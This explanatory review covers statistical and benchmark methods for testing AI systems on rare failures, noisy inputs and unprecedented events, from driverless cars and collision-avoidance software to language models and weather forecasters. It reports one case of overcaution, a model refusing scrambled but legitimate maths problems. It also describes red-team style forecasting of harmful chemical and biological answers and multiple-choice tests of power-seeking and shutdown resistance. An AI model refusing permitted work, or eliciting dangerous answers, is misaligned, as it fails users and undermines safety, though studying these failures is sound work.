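Feng and colleagues then tested a simulated driverless car on 400-metre trips along a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million trips in natural traffic but an average of 91,000 in the learned environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed on roughly one trip in 6.3 million in natural traffic and one in 310 in the learned environment, but the two estimates agreed after weighting. The number of trips fell by less than the crash rate rose because crashes with unequal weights provide less information. At these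 rates, the learned environment needed about 290 crashes, compared with 30 in natural traffic.

The same environment also worked for a second driving model without retraining, reducing the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. The team then tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reports reductions by factors of 1,000 to 100,000 overall. It calls the estimates "unbiased", meaning they match the simulated natural traffic on average. How well they match real roads depends on how realistic that simulation is. If people drive differently around a driverless car than they did when the data was recorded, the weights will be wrong.

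### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a good guess about where the failures are. Multilevel splitting approaches them in stages instead, using a score s(x) that rises as the system gets closer to failing and reaches 0 when it fails. Testers set levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 and write the failure probability as a product:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₍K−1₎)

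Each factor is the probability of reaching the next level from the current one. A failure with a probability of one in a billion becomes nine steps with a probability of one in ten, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each step. In the version that Webb and colleagues used, the procedure is:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the level so that the top tenth reach it, and discard the others.
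3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Make a long series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it back below the level. The rules for accepting changes keep the inputs in their original proportions above that level.
4. Repeat from the new inputs until the level reaches 0, then multiply the fractions that survived.

With 1,000 changes to each input, a round takes about ten million runs of the network, which is wasteful for common failures. But each further round covers failures ten times as rare, so covering a failure that occurs once in a trillion inputs takes about 120 million runs. Plain random testing would need a trillion runs to produce one failure on average.

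Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any permitted input can break a property, had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could be broken. Splitting found a violation of all 172, in about three seconds per property. Ten billion plain random samples took about three minutes and missed eight. Those misses fit the rule of three, since ten billion clean trials still allow a failure rate of 3 in ten billion.

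The researchers drew inputs uniformly from the permitted range, so a failure probability of one in a million means that a millionth of the possible inputs cause a failure. The car could fail far more often on a road where those inputs are common. The method accepts other input distributions, but someone has to supply them.

A result of zero also doesn't prove that there are no failures. The program stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a preset minimum. Splitting can miss a failure if the nearby inputs all get safe scores, because nothing leads the search towards it. Formal verification could rule out such a failure, but in 2018 it did not scale to ordinary image classifiers.

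### Forecasting from the largest risks in a sample

A chatbot may give no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 queries and then handle billions once it is deployed. By the rule of three, that test gives 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to producing a dangerous answer.

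A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will almost always look safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%. Rare failures also become likely over enough queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

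The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for many distributions Q follows a simple law when n is large:

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

The researchers estimate c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger n. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the law predicts that one query in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will exceed 10⁻¹. A model that looked safe in the test would then give a harmful answer about one time in ten to the most dangerous of 100,000 queries.

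To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making it. For four models from the Claude family, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings.

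The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (about 50-fold), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average (more than 3,000-fold). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

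In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or similar keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it does in practice.

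The largest deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the curve by a factor of a million, and nobody could check the forecast in advance. The fit uses only ten points, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption is doubtful for deliberate misuse, since people who want dangerous answers change their queries when the first attempts fail.

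### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. A simulator generates random disturbances at each moment, such as a pilot's turns. The algorithm looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, … that ends in failure:

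maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , subject to the last state being a failure

Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at time t. The most probable failure is more useful to find than the most dramatic one, because some failures are possible however good the software is. For example, no driving software can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its path at the last moment.

The researchers treat the search as a game in which the algorithm chooses the disturbances. At each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability is added to the score, so less likely disturbances bring larger penalties. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances has the highest total from these steps. If the run ends in failure, the algorithm gets a bonus. Otherwise, it loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. Near misses therefore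 score better than wide ones, which lets the search improve before it has found any failure.

A failure here was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm searched 100 two-aircraft encounters whose starting positions came from a model of US radar data, and found a near collision in 18. It found 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters with artificial starting positions. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

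Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. Another failure had a fixable cause. Three aircraft can all receive conflicting messages from one another and follow identical instructions, so they get closer horizontally without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

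The algorithm was choosing disturbances to cause collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. In almost six million simulated encounters with a later prototype, the near-collision rate was about 1.7 in 10,000. The search only calculates how likely each path is under the simulator's model. That helps rank the paths, but it isn't a failure rate because it doesn't cover all the other ways to fail. The ranking also depends on that model. Lee and colleagues judged that failures in which a pilot suddenly accelerates towards another aircraft were rarer in reality than the simulator implied, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive.

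When the search found no near collision, the researchers could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed it. The rule of three can't settle this, because it applies to trials drawn at random from the input distribution. Three thousand random trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but the same number chosen by an algorithm give no such bound, since the algorithm may have tried only inputs that don't cause failures. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about programs that search for harmful prompts, which can search the wrong kind of prompt or stop before they reach the worst one.

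A search that finds no failures is more informative if the same algorithm has a good record of finding known failures, as splitting had on the 172 breakable properties. That record shows how well the algorithm finds familiar kinds of failure. Estimating a failure rate would still require the probabilities of the inputs, and there are no records from which to estimate those for unprecedented inputs.

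## How are systems tested on noisy and degraded inputs?

Evaluators take inputs with known correct answers, alter them in ways that should leave the answers unchanged, and measure how far accuracy falls as the alterations get stronger. Strong recent language models handle stray punctuation and changed numbers much better than small ones do, but damaged words still lower their accuracy by several percentage points. These results depend on the altered inputs keeping their original answers, and in some published tests, some of them don't.

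### The basic procedure

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied typing errors in the usual way. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections, three that test reading and common sense and one, GSM8K, that contains school mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on the unaltered questions, then altered 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the words by either replacing one character with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent characters. They then scored the new responses against the original answers.

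The main experiments used four small open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They averaged 74% on the original questions and under 40% when 30% of the words had errors. Scores fell most in mathematics. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 62% with keyboard errors in 5% of the words to 19% with errors in 30%.

As a control, the researchers also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a question without damaging any word. Accuracy barely changed, so the extra length of the damaged text was not the main problem.

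Because every altered question has an unaltered original, evaluators can also compare a model's answers question by question. If its score on 100 questions drops from 80 to 75, five answers may have changed from right to wrong, or fifteen may have changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The second pattern means that the model's answers depend much more on wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turn this into a measure. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that a model answers correctly. The total variance in its right and wrong answers splits into two parts:

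total variance = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance between questions is high when some questions are consistently harder than others. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is high when the model answers the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The model's brittleness score is this average's share of the total variance. It was about half for most of the open-weight models tested and above 25% for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

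A model can have a high brittleness score and still make few errors. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness score is 51% because there is little other variance in its results. The score also includes ordinary randomness, since the researchers ran each version only once and a model can answer the same text differently from one run to the next.

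### Checking that the answer is still right

An altered input is valid if its recorded answer is still correct and the input still contains the information needed to find that answer. Altering a number can easily make an input invalid. For example, if a problem mentions a box of 16 pencils and a program swaps two characters to make it 61, the correct answer changes, but the scoring program still checks for the old one.

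Swaps that change a numeral can also change a problem's correct answer, which affects the results of Zhu and colleagues. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved in their original form, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap hit a numeral, compared with 33% when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral and that nobody could recover the original from the text. A model that calculates correctly with the new number has arguably not failed. The 33% suggests that errors in ordinary words do harm small models, although both percentages come from only 237 cases. Leaving numerals alone or recalculating the answers would have avoided the problem.

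Romanou and colleagues checked whether their alterations removed crucial information. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three human experts labelled 35 examples of each kind most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information was still present in 99.8% of the judged cases.

Another approach is to use only changes that a computer can undo. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) wrote a script to undo each of their changes and confirmed that it restored the original problem. Mathematical notation contains backslashes, and writing a line of it backwards can create the computer code for a backspace, which silently deletes a character. The researchers added spaces to prevent this, and added them to the baseline problems too to keep the comparison fair.

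Whether an image is valid can depend on the task. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen. A classifier should still label it "phone", but a system that inspects products for defects should flag it.

### ImageNet-C and its scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the procedure to images in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the ImageNet test set, producing 75 altered versions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, asks developers not to train on any of the 75, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles new kinds of damage.

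Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network mislabels at severity s of corruption c, and let A(s, c) be the same share for AlexNet, the reference network. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. A value below 1 means that the network generally makes fewer errors than AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

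A network can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on all images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

Suppose AlexNet mislabels 40% of clean images and an average of 80% of foggy ones, while a newer network mislabels 20% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 0.75, which looks like progress in fog. Its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 1, because fog adds 40 percentage points to both networks' error rates.

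Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet family, so the ResNets' advantage on damaged images came mostly from their better general accuracy. That comparison covers only early networks, so it can't establish how image models from 2025 or 2026 would do. If a model was trained on a vast collection of web images, it would also be hard to confirm that its training data contained none of the 75 corruptions or anything very like them.

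Averaging over corruptions hides large differences. In the random-seed experiment, ResNet-50's accuracy differed by more than 50 points between strongly brightened images and low-contrast ones.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also means that two networks can have the same average corruption error even if one mislabels more images. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 40% of brightened images and 80% of noisy ones. Network P mislabels 20% and 80%, so its corruption errors are 0.5 and 1. Network Q mislabels 40% of both, so its corruption errors are 1 and 0.5. Both average 0.75, although P mislabels half of the images and Q only 40%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error beside mCE, so readers can see such differences. It also notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

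Improving a network's results on ImageNet-C may also make it less robust in other ways. Spratling notes that a network built to tolerate changes in appearance is likely to confidently label more images of unknown objects. His broader benchmark adds such images, adversarial inputs and unrecognisable images to the clean and corrupted ones. He found that even networks trained with supposedly state-of-the-art methods made mistakes on some of these types of input.

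### Faulty sensors

Forecasting models predict future values from past readings. A broken sensor corrupts the readings but doesn't change the weather or the traffic, so the correct forecast stays the same. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, power from a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer and traffic on Californian freeways. It corrupts the previous 96 hours of readings and leaves the future values unchanged.

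SensorFault-Bench covers eight types of sensor fault, each with a severity from 0 (no fault) to 1. The table describes each fault at severity 1. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much a sensor's readings typically vary in the training data.

| Fault | Change to the readings at severity 1 |
|---|---|
| Drift | Offset of 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation | Variation shrinks to a quarter |
| Noise | Random errors with an SD as large as the sensor's own |
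| Spike | One false jump of 7.5 SD |
| Time stretch | Part of the record runs at a resampling factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Part of the record runs at a resampling factor of 0.1 |
| Stuck sensor | Frozen reading for the whole period |
| Missing data | Gap in half of the period, on all channels |

For every fault except missing data, higher severity means both worse faults and more failing sensors, up to half of those eligible. Windmann and colleagues chose the upper limits mainly to make datasets comparable, not to match how often or how badly real sensors fail. They warn that the same severity may not be physically equal for different kinds of sensor.

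For each fault, the degradation score is the ratio of two mean squared errors:

degradation = error with the fault / error on clean data

A score of 2 means that the fault doubles the error. The testers draw severities evenly from 0 to 1, so the score averages over the whole scale. Testing only at severity 1 would not distinguish a model that gets worse at low severity from one that gets worse only near severity 1.

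The main score is the model's worst among the eight faults, because a mean can hide a severe failure. If seven faults have a score of 1.1 and one has a score of 4, the mean is about 1.5, but a company whose sensors often fail in that one way would want to know about the 4. The individual scores are more useful to a company whose sensors never fail that way, since the worst fault can differ from one model to another.

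The model with the lowest error on clean data was often not the best under faults. For the wind turbine, a linear model and a convolutional network slightly beat GRU, a recurrent network, on clean data, but GRU had the lowest error and the lowest degradation in its worst scenario. For traffic, the transformer PatchTST had the lowest error on clean data but the second-highest degradation.

A low degradation score isn't enough either. A simple method that repeats the previous day's traffic scored only 1.21, but its error on clean data was nearly three times PatchTST's. Windmann and colleagues therefore report clean error, worst degradation and worst error under faults together, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

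Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training on these datasets, had the highest degradation on the transformer and traffic data. On the other two datasets, it was fairly stable but no more accurate on clean data than repeating the last reading.

Training methods meant to improve robustness helped only with some faults. Training on adversarial inputs reduced degradation on the air pollution and wind power datasets, where noise was usually the most damaging fault, but increased it on the traffic datasets, where missing or frozen readings did more harm. No method helped consistently across all the datasets and models.

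### Combined faults

SensorFault-Bench applies one fault at a time, but fog and motion blur can affect a camera at the same time. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three perturbations with six levels each, including zero, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests, or 916 if the order of the changes matters.

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) propose running only some of the 216 tests and predicting the results of the rest. One test has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. Their program, TestifAI, runs the 91 tests with two or fewer perturbations and estimates the results of the other 125.

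If the perturbations acted independently, multiplying a model's accuracies under each one would predict its accuracy under all of them combined. In the paper's example, a model has 90% accuracy under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third, so its predicted accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. This method works only if baseline accuracy is close to 100%. With a baseline of 90% and two harmless changes, multiplying gives 81%, although the true accuracy would still be 90%.

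Perturbations often interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest (a prediction method that combines many decision trees) on the results of the 91 tests. It also stops a test early once the running accuracy settles. On five tasks, including traffic-sign recognition and object detection from a car, it needed roughly 60 to 80% fewer model runs than testing every combination.

The paper reports an error of under 7% for its estimates of whole groups of tests. But the largest error was about 11 percentage points among the 27 combinations in which all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, where accuracy matters a great deal. More than 90% of the estimates for single combinations were within 10 points of the true value, but that figure includes the combinations used for training. Arif and colleagues recommend running some of the three-way tests when a tester suspects that the perturbations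 interact in ways that tests of pairs don't reveal.

Combining changes also makes it harder to judge whether a test image is still valid, because several mild changes can together make it unrecognisable. The researchers tried an automatic measure of how far altered images differ from ordinary ones. This measure could also be estimated from one- and two-way tests, but some images with the same value were recognisable and others were not, so a person still has to choose the cut-off for each application.

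The order of changes to an input can also matter. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of text changes to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. Reversing the order could substantially change the result, so a testing program that treats the two orders as one test would miss the difference.

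### Early tests of language models

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought software-style testing to language models. It lists the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and tests each in up to three ways. Some tests are simple cases that any competent system should get right. Others make a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another in an airline review. The rest make a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding a complaint to a review shouldn't make a system rate it as more positive.

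Later work found that even layout could matter. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied prompt details such as capitalisation, spacing and separators, and accuracy on one task changed by up to 76 percentage points. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one version they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Both figures are maximums, so they don't show what a typical user of those models would have experienced.

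### Changed numbers and changed methods

Stronger models are less sensitive to changed numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American competition problems. Twelve PhD students made two separate small edits to each problem, a simple one that left the method of solution intact and a hard one that made it fail. Both edits changed the answer, so a second annotator checked every new answer. The table shows percentage accuracy for six of the 18 models.

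| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits made almost no difference to the two reasoning models at the top, which work through a problem at length before answering. MetaMath lost two thirds of its score, and its results suggest that it had memorised training problems. After a simple edit, its accuracy fell from 32% to 7% on problems from the public training portion of MATH but rose slightly, from 5% to 8%, on problems from the test portion.

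The hard edits lowered every model's score, but they can't be treated like typing errors because many of them made the problem harder. To separate errors caused by added difficulty from those caused by reusing familiar methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the sampled errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied.

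One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting together, which is 1/12. The edited version puts the three in a random speaking order and requires the second speaker to have sat next to both of the others. This lowers the answer to 1/36, because the person in the middle speaks second only a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the edited version as the original problem and answered 1/12. The 40% and 25% figures each come from only 20 errors, so they are only a rough guide even to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, which both date from 2024.

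### Typing errors and padding in newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they picked the most damaging change in each category. The table shows the resulting accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. Word damage includes typos, deleted words and split words. Padding means stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

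| Model | Word damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the scores of the two smallest models in the table by 16 to 22 points and those of the commercial models by less than 2. Word damage lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, with little sign that larger or commercial models held up better. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score more than that of any open-weight model, but the researchers kept GPT-5's reasoning to a minimum, and another setting might have changed the result. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its standardised wording may be easier for language models than the varied phrasings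 people use.

These losses come from the worst change in each category, so a typical change does less harm. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2% on MMLU from typos alone. Small losses can still affect rankings. A single change reordered the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though some of those reorderings may be noise among models with similar scores.

More reasoning has not solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with more reasoning. Keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered its accuracy from 91% to 82% with reasoning off, and from 91% to 76% with reasoning set to high. The experiment used 100 questions from each of the four collections, so each average has a margin of error of about four points. Some altered numerals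 may also have changed the correct answers. The result is a reason to test reasoning settings separately, but doesn't establish that reasoning worsens the effect of typing errors.

The damage probably comes from how language models divide text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A typing error can break a familiar word into rare fragments, which the model then weights too heavily. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding errors to only part of a problem. Swapping characters in the sentences needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21 points, while doing the same in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

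Correcting the text before the model answered had mixed results. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on a reading test with keyboard errors, but lowered accuracy further on the same test with swapped characters, because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with the wrong word. Asking a small model to repair its own input lowered its accuracy on the reading test from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote passages that the questions depended on.

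### Scrambled problems

Golikov and colleagues altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME in 13 ways that went well beyond typing errors. These included reversing every word, writing the problem in a zigzag on a grid, and interleaving it with another problem letter by letter. The simplest change inserted "not not" before words. For all the others, the prompt explained how to decode the text, which a person could do with pen and paper.

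GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among open-weight models, Nemotron 7B lost 53% and Qwen3 30B lost 47%. Stronger models still had weaknesses. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it snaked up and down the columns.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate the model. A refusal should count as a failure because it gives the user no solution, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the mathematics. The paper's charts report refusals separately from wrong answers.

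The paper concludes that many models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. The scrambled problems alone can't establish this, because a model must decode the text before reasoning about it, and a decoding error can by itself make the answer wrong. Decoding also uses output tokens, and the researchers counted any response that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens as a failure.

In a separate experiment without the decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that last problem as the number of earlier problems grew, which suggests that a model's own earlier work can distract it.

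Subject experts can often find more damaging changes than a script can. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on mathematical reasoning, uses automatic edits, such as new names, typos and irrelevant facts, as well as edits by experts, who exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions without changing the answer. On one problem, expert edits cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 70% to 20%. The experts were looking for edits that would make models fail, so the result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would see such a drop.

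## How can anyone test on inputs that have no precedent?

Testers can't draw an unprecedented input from past data, so they use substitutes. They can leave the most extreme recorded cases out of a model's training data, wait for record-breaking cases to occur after training, or construct plausible cases that have never happened. Tests suggest that AI weather models can often forecast an event that is new to one region if similar events have happened elsewhere. There is much weaker evidence that they can forecast an event more intense than any in their training data.

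An unprecedented input often has no known answer. A blurred photograph keeps the label of the original, but nobody knows how much rain would fall in a storm that has never occurred. Weather forecasting is a useful test case because forecasts can be compared with the actual weather within days, and with physics-based forecasts that don't depend on past examples of similar weather.

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations of atmospheric motion. As Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*, those equations don't change when the weather breaks a historical record. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, usually about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores. The review *Comparing Data-Driven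 and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI model, GraphCast, did better than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. Physics-based models also have faults, including limited resolution and rough approximations of storm clouds, so their forecasts are useful for comparison but can't be assumed correct.

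### Withholding the strongest storms

The most direct test is to remove the extremes from the training data and retrain the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event that has not yet been observed or, in this experiment, one missing from the training data. The researchers trained several copies of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One copy had all the data, and another had no cyclones of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three strongest classes. They then tested the copies on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

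All the copies forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so an average score would not have distinguished them. But the copy trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned from weaker cyclones how much further a storm could intensify.

Other copies were trained without the strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, which suggests that they had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

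The great advantage of withholding over other methods is that testers know exactly what the model has not seen and what actually happened. However, they test a copy of the model, not the one people use. The gap in this experiment was also wide, since Category 2 ends at winds of 95 knots and Category 5 begins at 137. Many real records are broken by much smaller margins, so the experiment is better evidence about large jumps than about small ones.

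### Extrapolation and translocation

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about twice the highest rainfall for that region in the training data of two AI weather models, GraphCast and FuXi. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, examined the models' forecasts of the storm. GraphCast predicted it accurately eight days ahead. FuXi also predicted a storm but underestimated the rain, especially in its earlier forecasts.

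The researchers considered two explanations for GraphCast's success. One was extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker events what a stronger one would be like. The other was translocation, in which it learns from equally strong events elsewhere. They found no evidence of extrapolation, but they did find evidence of translocation, since the training data contained comparable or stronger storms with similar dynamics in other regions, and GraphCast's network can use patterns from anywhere on the globe.

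This matches the cyclone experiment, in which removing one ocean's strong storms from the training data did much less harm than removing those from every ocean. It also means "unprecedented" needs a stated scope. The Dubai storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but a global model's training data included something like it.

An input can also be unfamiliar without being extreme in strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, another AI model, on cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. The model beat physics-based models overall but did poorly on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A test limited to storms with record wind or rain could miss these cases.

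### Waiting for records to fall

Testers who can't retrain a model can wait for unprecedented events to occur and test it on those. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the hottest, coldest and windiest conditions in ERA5 at each location from 1979 to 2017, then compared forecasts of later events that broke those records. The forecasts came from three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, HRES. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have structural difficulty extrapolating.

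Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that conclusion, because these AI models give a single forecast and their training rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The model would forecast the average, 41°C. If testers look only at days that broke the record, the temperature was 42 or 44°C, so the forecast was on average 2 degrees too low. For days that broke it by more than 3 degrees, the forecast was 3 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast was based on the exact odds. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it doesn't smooth extremes away in the same way.

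A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In the example, a good ensemble would give a 50% chance of a new record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They measured how far an observation x went beyond the local record r for that month as

depth = (x − r)/s

where s is the typical year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. For cold records, the sign is reversed and s comes from the monthly minimum. The table shows how much better the AI ensembles scored than the physics-based one two days ahead, on a measure that penalises both missed records and false alarms. A case is one grid cell at one time.

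| | Cases beyond the record | AI improvement at the record | Cases beyond depth 2 | AI improvement at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18–34% | 28 | 55–62% |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34–41% | 203 | 20–42% |

For wind, three of the AI ensembles scored 16 to 19% better at the record, but the fourth, a reduced version of the GenCast model, scored 29% worse.

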